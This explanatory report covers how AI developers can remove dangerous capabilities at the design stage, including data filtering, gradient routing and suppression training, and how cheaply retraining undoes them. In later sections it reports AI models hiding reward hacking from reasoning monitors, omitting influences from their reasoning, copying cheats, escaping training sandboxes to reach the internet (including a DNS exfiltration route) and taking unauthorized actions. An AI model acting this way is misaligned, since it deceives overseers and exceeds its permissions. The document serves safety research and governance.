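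The published measurements support part of each position. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering out medical documents raised the loss on medical questions by 1.27, on biology questions by 0.44 and on general questions by 0.03. With token filtering, the increases were 3.04, 1.01 and 0.12. In both cases, the loss on biology rose about a third as much as the loss on medicine, and the loss on general questions barely rose. A filter for weapons knowledge would be much narrower than one for medicine, so it should do less damage to other subjects. But it would also be less effective if the dangerous ability depends on knowledge that biologists use every day.

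In its reply, the *Deep Ignorance* team suggests that a developer could avoid the choice by pretraining one model on filtered data for public release, then training a copy on the missing material for approved scientists. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that the developer could add the knowledge back fairly efficiently. Roland and colleagues point out that pretraining a separate model for every combination of subjects would be far more expensive, because each combination needs its own run.

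This arrangement makes sense for a company that keeps its weights private. A developer that publishes weights has fewer other safeguards, so an imperfect data filter is more useful to it. But attackers can restore the missing knowledge to a published model for a modest sum, and the developer cannot offer scientists a fuller version without trusting them to keep it secure.

### Which developers filter

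O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had all publicly mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content. None had said precisely what they removed, how they found it, how much there was or how they checked the result. Anthropic mentioned filtering the data for Claude Opus 4, but still could not rule out that the model could give substantial help with weapons. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these filters removed a hazard, reduced it or made no measurable difference.

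More recently, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data before pretraining, and leaves filters tailored to individual harms for future work. These first filters address privacy and offensive output, but a model trained on the remaining data can still learn about pathogens.

Developers of biological models have been more specific. Besides the exclusions in Evo 2, the training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, leaves out a large set of viral proteins. Evo 2's developers named what they had excluded, so Wei and colleagues could test whether the exclusion held.

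## Choosing the architecture and the training set-up

Before the design freeze, a developer also chooses the model's structure and how to train it. If a data filter would not cleanly remove a dangerous subject, the developer can store that knowledge in a part of the model that is easy to delete, or train the model to be bad at the subject. Both methods require the developer to identify the hazard first, because the developer has to supply examples of it. Other choices limit a whole class of hazards without anyone having to list them. For example, a model with no internet connection during training can't damage a website during that time, even in a way nobody has imagined.

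Some of these choices remove a hazard, while others only reveal or contain it. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the hazard would return if someone switched the measure off. If a company disconnects an output filter, the harmful outputs return at once, so the filter only contained the hazard. A design that removes a hazard leaves nothing to switch off, as with a bungalow, which has no stairs for people to fall down.

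### Confining a capability to removable parameters

In ordinary training, every document can change every parameter. What a model learns about viruses gets mixed up with what it learns about grammar and cooking, and afterwards nobody knows which parameters to delete. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed settling this in advance. They reserve some parameters for the target domain and use documents on that subject to change only those. In simplified form, each training step becomes

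new parameter = old parameter − step size × mask × gradient

The mask is 1 if the document may change that parameter and 0 if not. After training, the developer deletes the reserved parameters, then briefly trains the rest in the ordinary way to repair the damage the deletion caused.

Routing is more useful when the labels are incomplete, because a developer who can label all the documents could filter them out instead. Cloud's group trained a model with 303 million parameters and routed a single token, "California", to one of the model's internal values. After training, the same value was also linked to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the group had not routed. They call this effect absorption. Once the reserved part can handle the labelled examples, it also helps to predict similar unlabelled text, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the model to learn the subject.

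They then tried the method on virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing just 20 tokens such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the reserved part raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so at first the damage wasn't limited to biology. After a short repair and brief retraining on two biology documents, far fewer than an attacker would use, the increases were 0.18 on the biology text and 0.03 on the web text. The biology figure was almost the same when they left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, so the model had lost more than its ability to predict those words.

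*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved the method by sorting text into three groups. Text clearly in the target domain changes only the reserved parameters. Text clearly outside it trains the model with the reserved parameters switched off, so the model learns to work without them. Text that might belong to the domain trains the whole model in the usual way.

They measured how much knowledge escapes into the rest of the model when labels are missing. A model with 64 million parameters read children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target domain. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens:

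leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from every document the filter misses. With the alternative to filtering, leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

In a more realistic test, Shilov's group removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. For any given loss on other subjects, this model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data, whether the filter removed only biology or also medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5 to 6%. Restoring biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as with the wider filter, compared with 85 million for the narrower filter and 13 million for a model treated with RMU. RMU is a method that disrupts a finished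 model's internal response to a subject.

Removable parameters therefore seem about as durable as filtering, which is not very durable. At the chip speed Maiwald and colleagues assume, one chip would take about 15 minutes to retrain the Wikipedia model, including on the ordinary text that Shilov's group mixed in. A larger model would cost more to retrain, but the cost would probably still be modest, as with filtering.

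### Several versions from one training run

A developer who uses removable parameters gets two models from one training run, one with those parameters and one without. Roland and colleagues extended this to several subjects by adding a small module for each. Their main model had 800 million parameters and modules of 49 million each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Any combination of the four modules can be switched on, giving 16 versions. They compared five of these versions with five separately filtered models. The modular model performed about as well and used a fifth of the training compute.

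The researchers report results as a compute ratio, the share of its training that an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. A ratio of 0 on a removed subject would mean that removal was complete, and 1 would mean that it had no effect. When the researchers labelled only half the training data, the ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering. Modules therefore worked much better than filtering when labels were missing, but the model without its modules still predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 60% of its training.

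Part of the reason is that the researchers let text on a removable subject change the shared parameters some of the time, because that text also teaches things that are useful elsewhere. They tested the two extremes on children's stories, treating some topics as removable. When stories on those topics never changed the shared parameters, the ratio was 0.90 on ordinary stories and 0.69 on removed topics. When they always did, the ratios rose to 0.97 and 0.89. A developer can choose a point between these extremes but has to accept some loss of general ability or some leftover knowledge of the removed topics.

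Roland and colleagues don't know how modules interact with post-training. This is a serious gap, because post-training can add a lot to a model's capabilities and might rebuild the missing capability in the shared parameters. They also measured only loss, so it is unclear whether the reduced model would fail at a dangerous task.

Whether a modular design removes a hazard depends on what the developer does with the modules. If the developer deletes the virology module and publishes the remaining weights, people who download them would have to retrain the model to restore the capability, so the hazard is removed to the extent that the module contained it. If the developer keeps the complete model and switches the module on only for approved scientists, it has installed an access control. A thief who copies the weights still gets the module, and a customer whose account has the wrong setting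 may be able to use it.

Even when knowledge has really been deleted from a model, scaffolding can partly undo the deletion by supplying the missing facts in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have this weakness, as filtering does.

### Training against a subject

Glarou and Jaggi go a step further than filtering and use some of the removed documents as negative examples. Their method is called DETER, and they tested it with medicine as the target domain. They rank the documents by medical content and remove the highest-ranking ones, up to 20% of all tokens. The model pretrains on what is left. After every 50 ordinary steps, it takes one step in the opposite direction on documents from the most medical 5%:

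ordinary step: new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient of the loss on retained text

suppression step: new parameters = old parameters + c × η × gradient of the loss on medical text

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and c is the strength of the suppression. The plus sign means that the step makes the model worse at predicting medical text. Glarou and Jaggi set c to 5 for most of their models and to 3 for the largest. They compared this rule with six more elaborate ones in their smallest model, and it gave the best balance between resistance and general performance.

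They then retrained each model on medical papers until its loss on such papers matched that of an unfiltered model of the same size:

| Parameters | Tokens to undo filtering | Tokens to undo filtering with suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1,580,000 | 13.5 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 2,090,000 | 20.4 |

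The ratio rises encouragingly fast with model size, but it is large partly because filtering alone was so easy to undo. An attacker would need 2.09 million tokens, about the length of a few hundred scientific papers, or 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data. At the speed Maiwald's group assume, one chip would finish that retraining in less than a minute. Suppression would have to make retraining many thousands of times more expensive to deter someone with a modest budget.

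Matching the loss on medical papers did not fully restore medical ability. On medical exam questions, the two largest suppressed models remained worse than the filtered ones even after much longer retraining, though by then they were no worse than models trained with token filtering.

Suppression did little harm to general performance. In the largest model, the loss on ordinary text was 0.01 higher than without any filter. The loss on biology questions rose by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone. Labeling mistakes matter more in suppression than in filtering, because the model may be trained against a harmless document that a filter would have left out.

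A developer who tests only the finished model can choose the worse training set-up, as one side experiment shows. Training software keeps a running record of recent gradients to smooth its steps, and Glarou and Jaggi normally keep separate records for ordinary and suppression steps. When they used one shared record in their smallest model, suppression looked far stronger, with medical loss rising by 10.99 instead of 0.47. But loss on biology text rose by 25.60 instead of 0.57, and retraining took about the same number of tokens either way.

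### When to begin suppression

Glarou and Jaggi also varied the point at which suppression begins, while keeping the number of suppression steps the same. The table shows how many times as much retraining each model needed as one with filtering alone:

| Parameters | From the start | After 20% of pretraining | After 60% of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 224 million | 4.1 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
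| 521 million | 13.5 | not reported | 16.0 |

At each size, the latest start gave the most resistance. But in the 521-million-parameter model, starting from the beginning gave about 85% as much resistance and did less harm to biology and general knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that early in training a model has not yet separated medicine from related subjects, so suppressing medical knowledge also damages the others. Larger models may separate them sooner.

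A developer who learns of a hazard when the run is 60% complete is past the design freeze, and the model has already trained on the relevant documents. Glarou and Jaggi tested something close to this in their smallest model by starting suppression at 60% without having filtered anything. This still made retraining harder, but much less efficiently than suppression combined with filtering. They warn that a larger model might have room to keep the knowledge despite the suppression steps. The result suggests that developers could act on a hazard they identify during the run, but it is too early to rely on this for a large model.

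### Reasoning in readable text

The remaining choices need no list of hazards. One is whether a model has to write its reasoning in words.

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers. If a calculation needs more steps than the layers can handle, the model has to send results from the last layer back to the first. In an ordinary model, the only route back is the token it writes, which people can read. A designer can instead feed the last layer's internal values back into the first layer, so that the model reasons without words.

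Wordless reasoning can carry far more information than written reasoning. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log2(100,000) ≈ 17 bits. A set of 4,096 internal values at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as much, although a model would not use all of it. Requiring a model to reason in text could therefore make it less capable. In 2024 Hao and colleagues at Meta compared the two designs using GPT-2. Wordless reasoning did better on a set of logic puzzles (97% solved, against 78%) but worse on a set of school mathematics problems (34%, against 43%). GPT-2 is too small for these results to settle how much capability a leading model would lose by reasoning in text.

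Written reasoning makes some misbehaviour easier to catch. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another for reward hacking. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalized the monitored model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. A developer who wants the benefit therefore has to avoid training the model on the content of its reasoning.

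A model's written reasoning can be incomplete even without such pressure. Researchers at Anthropic put hints in questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had changed the model's answer. A model may also not need to write out any steps for a harmful act if the reasoning is simple enough to happen within its layers.

Readable reasoning gives people a chance to notice a hazard but does not remove it. A model that plans a cyberattack in plain English is as capable as one that plans it silently. Scaffolding cannot make the reasoning wordless, because that takes further training, but whoever runs the model can stop reading its reasoning.

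Designers can also try to make the layers themselves easier to understand, though this too would reveal hazards without removing them. Barez and colleagues survey several training methods meant to narrow the gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. One of these, weight-sparse training, sets most of a model's connections to zero so that researchers can trace the few that matter. When OpenAI researchers tried this in 2025, the models became easier to understand but less capable, and the researchers had trouble extending the method beyond tens of millions of active connections.

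### Models that answer questions without pursuing goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, want to remove a broad class of hazards: those in which people lose control of an AI system that pursues goals of its own. They argue that such a system needs three things:

- a range of actions it can take
- goals, meaning that it prefers some outcomes to others
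- intelligence, meaning knowledge and the ability to reason with it

"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" argues that an AI needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act to escape human control, so taking away any one of these should prevent most hazards of that kind. The paper proposes a system called Scientist AI that is intelligent but has no goals and can act only by giving probabilities.

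It has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. Each theory gets a weight:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length of the theory in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

The first factor favours simple theories and the second favours theories that fit the data. The probability of an answer is then an average over all the theories:

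P(answer) = sum over theories of [weight × probability of the answer if the theory is true]

with the weights scaled to add up to 1. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but one takes 3 more bits to describe. The simpler theory gets 8/9 of the weight and the other gets 1/9. If they give an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the system should answer 0.81.

Scientist AI is meant to be safe because exactly one number is the correct answer given the data and the question, so the system has no freedom to choose an answer for its effect on the world. A chatbot trained to please people has many acceptable replies and can learn to prefer some of them. Bengio and colleagues also expect more computing power to bring Scientist AI closer to the correct answer, whereas they see evidence that current models become more prone to deception as they grow.

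A forecast can still influence events. For example, a prediction about an election can affect how people vote. To prevent this, the designers would ask the system what would happen in a world where it did not exist.

The proposal is a research plan that rests more on arguments than on experiments. Its weakest point is the step from the ideal calculation to a working system. Nobody can add up all possible theories, so a neural network has to approximate the sum. Wherever the approximation is inaccurate, more than one output is possible again, and the guarantee no longer holds exactly.

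The design also does not prevent misuse. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use Scientist AI to design a biological weapon or plan a propaganda campaign. The design would remove one class of hazard but leave most of the dangerous capabilities discussed so far.

The main loss is the ability to act. A customer who wants software written, tested and installed would instead get an assessment of which changes are likely to work. Bengio and colleagues think the system could still speed up science by estimating which experiment would be most informative.

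Scaffolding can restore much of what the design leaves out. A simple program could ask the system what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. The paper proposing the design describes this possibility. In 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4 came out, an outside programmer released AutoGPT, a similar program that ran GPT-4 in a loop as an agent. Early agents like this often got stuck, and they became much more useful after developers began training models for such work. Leaving out that training would probably make a model a worse agent, but it would not prevent people from turning it into one.

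As a defence, Bengio and colleagues suggest that another copy of Scientist AI estimate the harm that each question and answer could cause, and block any whose estimated harm is above a threshold. In Hendershot's terms this is an active control, and anyone who has the weights can leave it out. The model alone does not have the hazard, but a system that includes the model can.

### Limits on memory

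Bengio and colleagues argue that a system needs some lasting state to keep track of a goal, so their inference machine is stateless, meaning it treats each question as if it were the first. Such a system could not gather information in one conversation and act on it in another for any purpose.

Limiting a model's memory may not prevent it from having goals, because its weights also persist between conversations. If training has given the model a preference, it starts every new conversation with that preference, even though it remembers nothing. In Anthropic's blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 needed no memory of earlier conversations, because the scenario contained all the relevant information. Limiting memory should work better against plans that have to extend over many sessions.

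The best evidence for limiting memory comes from teams of agents. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied cheats they found in a shared record of their teammates' work. Removing the record would have prevented this copying, but it would also have stopped the agents from building on each other's honest solutions.

A developer that limited memory would also give up much of what makes agents valuable. The attack on HAWK took copies of Mythos Preview about 60 hours, and no agent can work for that long without some way to keep its earlier results. So customers have a strong incentive to add memory themselves, which is easy to do with a program that saves the model's notes in a file and pastes them into the next prompt. A developer that sells access can refuse to store such notes on its own computers, but it can't stop customers from storing them on theirs. A limit on memory therefore restricts a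 particular service more than the model itself.

### Limits on learning after release

A developer can also keep a model's weights fixed after release. If the weights change with use, the results of tests done before release gradually stop applying to the model. For example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was designed to learn from its conversations on Twitter, began posting racist messages within a day of its launch in March 2016, and Microsoft withdrew it.

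Tay was a primitive system, but GPT-4o's emergent misalignment after training on insecure code shows that modern models can also change quickly. A model that kept learning from its users might change in a similar way without anyone having chosen the training examples. Keeping the weights fixed prevents all changes of this kind, including ones nobody has thought of, but it does not remove hazards already in the weights.

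But a model with frozen weights can't learn a customer's way of working from experience, and its knowledge goes out of date. Scaffolding can make up for some of this. An agent can take notes on what it has learned and read them before its next task, so the system improves while the weights stay the same. If the weights are published, keeping them frozen is only a recommendation, since anyone can train the model further.

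### Training without live internet access

Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI has replaced live Internet access with a stored copy of the web when training its most advanced models. Pretraining already uses stored text, so the change matters most in later training, when a model practises tasks with tools such as a browser. The model can still search and read pages, but its actions should not reach real websites.

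OpenAI decided to cut off live internet access during frontier model training after a series of incidents, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the models had reached the internet. OpenAI was responding to what had already happened and did not have to predict what the next model might do online, because a stored copy protects real websites equally well from planned attacks, careless mistakes and forms submitted by accident.

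How much protection isolation gives depends on the computers that hold the model. If they had no physical connection to the outside, there would be no software barrier to switch off, and the hazard would be absent throughout training. But a large training run depends on many connected machines, so software usually has to block the routes out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes this work as containing models in sandboxed environments, meaning closed-off computer systems. This is a strong control, but it needs constant inspection. Constantin reports that OpenAI's own agents tested the new barriers and found holes in them.

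Training on stored web pages gives a model less realistic practice. A stored page can't accept a payment, log a user in or show today's news, so the model may learn less about sites that respond to what it does. OpenAI can build imitation sites to fill the gap, but this takes work, and the imitations will miss some of the oddities of real sites. A model that has practised only on imitations might also behave differently when it first uses the real web.

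Keeping the model in a closed system protects the world from it only during training. The model can still learn to find and exploit software flaws there, and it keeps those skills afterwards. Customers who want an agent to book travel or check prices will use ordinary scaffolding to connect it to the internet on its first day of use.

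## Deciding before the evidence is complete

A developer has to choose a model's data and architecture before the main pretraining run, but most tests need a finished model. People faced this problem long before AI, and the British researcher David Collingridge described it as a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know the effects, "control has become costly and slow".

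Collingridge uses the motor car as an example. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. People could act on the dust because they could see it. Nobody could foresee the later effects of mass car ownership with enough confidence to justify restricting cars. By the time those effects became clear, people had already built suburbs and industries around the car.

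With AI, the early stage is much shorter. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in only four years, models went from hardly being able to program to doing most of the coding at leading AI companies.

### Replies to the dilemma

One response is to look ahead more carefully and stop at agreed points to review what people have learned. In 2011 a British research council did this with a planned test of geoengineering equipment, in which a balloon would hold up a kilometre-long hose. A panel had to approve the test first. It asked for more work, and the team cancelled the test in 2012. The review came while cancelling was still cheap, and the equivalent point for an AI model is just before the main pretraining run.

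Others reply that early ignorance and the later loss of control are both less severe than the dilemma implies. People described several of today's AI hazards years before anyone observed them in a model. Late control can also succeed. In 1987, two years after scientists reported the ozone loss over Antarctica, governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons, and production later almost stopped. But nobody can recall the gases already in the air, which last for decades, or a model's weights once a developer has published them.

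Collingridge's own reply was to rely less on forecasts and to prefer choices whose mistakes people can notice quickly and correct easily. For a developer, this favours filtering a subject out of the training data when in doubt. The developer can train the model on that subject later, fairly efficiently if Rathi and Radford's results hold for larger models, whereas a developer who regrets including it has to repeat most of the pretraining or rely on controls. The same reasoning favours keeping the weights private until the tests are finished.

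### A decision with invented numbers

Suppose a developer suspects that a certain group of documents will give the planned model a dangerous capability. Leaving the documents out is worthwhile if

p × q × H > c

Here p is the chance that the hazard is real, and H is the harm it would cause if the developer did nothing. q is the share of H that filtering would prevent, after allowing for people who restore the capability. c is the downside of filtering, including any useful knowledge the model loses.

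All the numbers in this example are invented. Let p be 0.2, H be 1,000 and c be 50, with harm and cost in the same units, such as millions of dollars:

| q | Expected harm prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 50 | −30 |

The developer should filter if q is 0.5 but not if q is 0.1, although the hazard is equally likely and equally harmful in both cases. People arguing about whether a hazard is real can therefore overlook the more important question of how well the remedy works. If attackers can download the weights and retrain the model for less than $100, as Maiwald and colleagues estimate for the *Deep Ignorance* filter, q may be low even if the filter works perfectly on the day of release.

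A developer that keeps its weights private can expect a higher q, because it controls who trains the model further. But it can also filter the model's outputs. If those filters would prevent 60% of the harm anyway, removing the documents can prevent only part of the remaining 400. At q = 0.5, the benefit then falls to 0.2 × 0.5 × 400 = 40, which is less than the cost. With the other numbers unchanged, removing the documents is worthwhile only if other controls prevent less than half the harm.

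The answer also depends on H. If the harm would be 10,000 instead of 1,000, filtering is worthwhile even at q = 0.1, because it prevents an expected harm of 200 at a cost of 50. For a hazard like a pandemic, people can easily disagree about H by a factor of ten, and testing the model won't settle the disagreement. A developer choosing between two precautions against the same hazard has to rely on q and c, because a very large H can seem to justify almost any precaution.

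### What a pilot run is worth

Before the freeze, the developer can train a small pilot model to get a better estimate of p. The pilot has value only if some possible result would change the decision.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pilot raises an alarm for 80% of real hazards and 10% of harmless suspicions. In 100 decisions like the one above, 20 suspected hazards are real and 80 are not. The pilot raises 16 correct alarms and 8 false ones. After an alarm, the chance that the hazard is real is 16/24, or 67%. Without an alarm, it is 4/76, or about 5%.

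At q = 0.5, the developer should filter whenever p is above 0.1, so it should filter only after an alarm. Over the 100 decisions, filtering after the 24 alarms prevents 16 × 500 = 8,000 of harm and costs 24 × 50 = 1,200, a net benefit of 68 per decision. Filtering every time would give a net benefit of 50 per decision, so the pilot is worth up to 18 per decision.

The same calculation for two other pilots shows how much depends on their accuracy:

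| Pilot | Real hazards that raise an alarm | False alarms | Value at q = 0.5 | Value at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 40 | 10 |
| Good | 80% | 10% | 18 | 4 |
| Weak | 50% | 10% | 0 | 1 |

At q = 0.5, the weak pilot can't change the developer's decision. Even if it raises no alarm, the chance of a real hazard is still 12%, so the developer should filter the documents anyway. With 10% false alarms, a pilot has to detect more than 60% of real hazards before a result of no alarm can justify leaving the documents in.

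Ordinary pilot runs probably fall short of this for the most serious capabilities. A small model will usually fail at planning a cyberattack whether or not the full-sized model will succeed, so its failure provides little information about p. Developers can forecast from its loss, but loss doesn't reliably predict success on a task.

A pilot is more useful for estimating q. The developer can train two small models, one with the documents and one without, then retrain the second and measure how much data and computing it takes to restore the capability. The result must still hold at a larger scale, but the small model doesn't have to be dangerous. The pilot should also add little to the budget, because a company that already trains many small models before the freeze can afford a few more with different data. Lourie and colleagues point out that experiments, not the final training run, now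 account for most of the cost of developing a model.

### Learning from the previous model

The best evidence about a new model often comes from its predecessor. If testers find a hazard too late to design it out of one model, the developer can still design it out of the next, but only if the developer characterizes the hazard before that model's design is frozen.

Training and testing use up part of the time available. Suppose a company freezes a new design every six months and takes four months to train and release each model. If testers then need one month to find and characterize a hazard, the company learns of it a month before the next freeze. If they need five months, the company learns of it nine months after the first freeze, when it has been training the next model for three months. The earliest design it can change is then the third, which freezes at month twelve.

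Whether real companies meet this condition depends on the hazard. Testers can run a new model through a set of hacking exercises in days or weeks. Trials that compare people with and without a model take months to plan, run and analyse, while frontier models "advance week to week", according to Vaccaro and colleagues. That comparison slightly overstates the problem, because several releases can share one pretrained model. OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex two months apart. It does not publish the dates of its design freezes, but they are probably further apart.

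A failure of containment at OpenAI shows how quickly a company can learn from a serious incident. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, an unreleased research model got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI began treating this as a security incident on 5 July and published its report on 26 August, about seven weeks later, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI's report explains that agents had passed each other messages by writing files to an internal software store, which they had also used to reach the internet.

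Seven weeks is fast enough for almost any release schedule, but OpenAI learned too narrow a lesson. On 20 September, an agent working on a search task found another way out. It used the training system's domain name service, which translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI had identified the hazard and understood one route to it, but removing the hazard would have required closing every route.

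Companies can also learn from each other's models if they disclose what they find. A firm that keeps a finding to itself leaves its competitors to discover the same hazard after their own freezes. Chemical companies had that problem when they kept their test results private. OpenAI's policy lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and an internal Safety Advisory Group decides when people disagree.

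Published weights limit how much a developer can gain by learning from one generation to the next. Removing a capability from the new model does not remove it from the old one, which people can keep using and improving with better scaffolding. If the old model already makes 70% of the harm possible in the invented example, the new design can affect only the remaining 300, and filtering at q = 0.5 prevents an expected 30 at a cost of 50. A competitor's open model has the same effect. Filtering the new model is therefore most useful when the capability would be well beyond anything already available, which is also when the previous model offers the least evidence about it.

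### What companies and regulators require

Most current rules apply to a model that already exists. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares AI companies' safety policies and describes commitments to stop development if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready. It lists testing during training, before deployment and after deployment.

OpenAI moves its models through three stages: research, use by its own staff, and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, a model has to pass a safety review before each move, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. During research the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Moving from research to staff use gives the model access to the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages.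 Before allowing this, OpenAI tests the model's behaviour, partly by replaying records of real programming work.

That review comes after pretraining, so it can detect a hazard but not keep it out of the design. It can also come after very demanding use. OpenAI says, for example, that it set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics while the model was still at the research stage.

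Another OpenAI document, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), proposes a requirement closer to the start of training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, complete, evidence-based arguments about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats safety cases as a goal to work towards because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. But reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, so the requirement would take effect after the design freeze.

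OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a stricter rule for models at its Critical level. The company must have safeguards in place while it is developing such a model, even if it never plans to release it. This reduces the danger from theft or escape. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI now regards the original framework, written mostly in December 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. Companies have to write such rules early, so they face Collingridge's dilemma.

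Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, and the company can meet it through either observed or expected progress. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed in current models. A rule like this lets a forecast trigger action before anyone observes the capability, though the company still has to decide how confident it must be in the forecast.

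Later that month, Anthropic postponed a design freeze. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company delayed its next pretraining run, planned for November, by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei presented the delay as a precaution that no incident had prompted. Earlier in the year, by contrast, the company had paused parts of its training only after things went wrong. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), those pauses gave it time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the closed systems in which models train.

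A delay at this point has an advantage over a later one because the data and architecture are still easy to change. However, Anthropic has not announced that it is using the time to remove a capability from the model. Outsiders also can't easily check how much the delay slowed the company down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, and one commenter there asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway.

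European law applies before pretraining, but mostly to collect information. Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations of training compute. The Commission's guidelines ask companies to estimate a model's training compute before the main run begins. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Companies that sign it agree to estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk level they have reached so far, and to run lighter tests at points they choose in advance. The code lists data filtering as a possible safeguard, but it does not require developers to filter data or to show before pretraining that they have tried to design a hazard out.

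OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets the EU code and a California law, mainly covers models it has released. It is more cautious about the limits of testing. It treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it requires the company to record foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its safety argument.

A threshold based on training compute can also miss dangerous models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that new laws assumed progress would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. Reasoning did bring large gains, as Caputo expected, although the sharp fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 suggests that pretraining could still bring improvements too. The largest K2-Horizon model, which is open, reached 84.9% on graduate-level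 science questions with about a fifth of the pretraining compute needed to meet the European threshold. It uses 23 billion parameters for each token and was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 6 × 23 billion × 15 trillion = 2 × 10^24 operations.

### Acting on suspicion or waiting for tests

OpenAI has acted on suspicion several times. In December 2025 it warned about cybersecurity, two months before it first rated a model High. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reports that the company was already training models to respond safely to harmful requests. In August 2026 it announced that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level, and that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, after further tests, so a company that waited for confirmation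 would have lost weeks of preparation.

These successes are easier to justify than eliminating the hazards at the design stage would have been. A company can remove a safeguard or restart a paused run if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. But if it has filtered a subject out of the training data, it has to train the model further to put the subject back, and customers who found the model less useful may already have switched to a competitor. Amodei considers even a six-week delay "very substantial" when American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

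The case for acting early also depends on how much careful work can reduce the danger later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers' choices can make the risks very small and that companies should slow down but not stop. Amodei thinks stopping would give up great benefits and risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts this optimism about the risks without defending it, and considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". If later safeguards are as weak as Mowshowitz fears, removing hazards early would prevent more harm.

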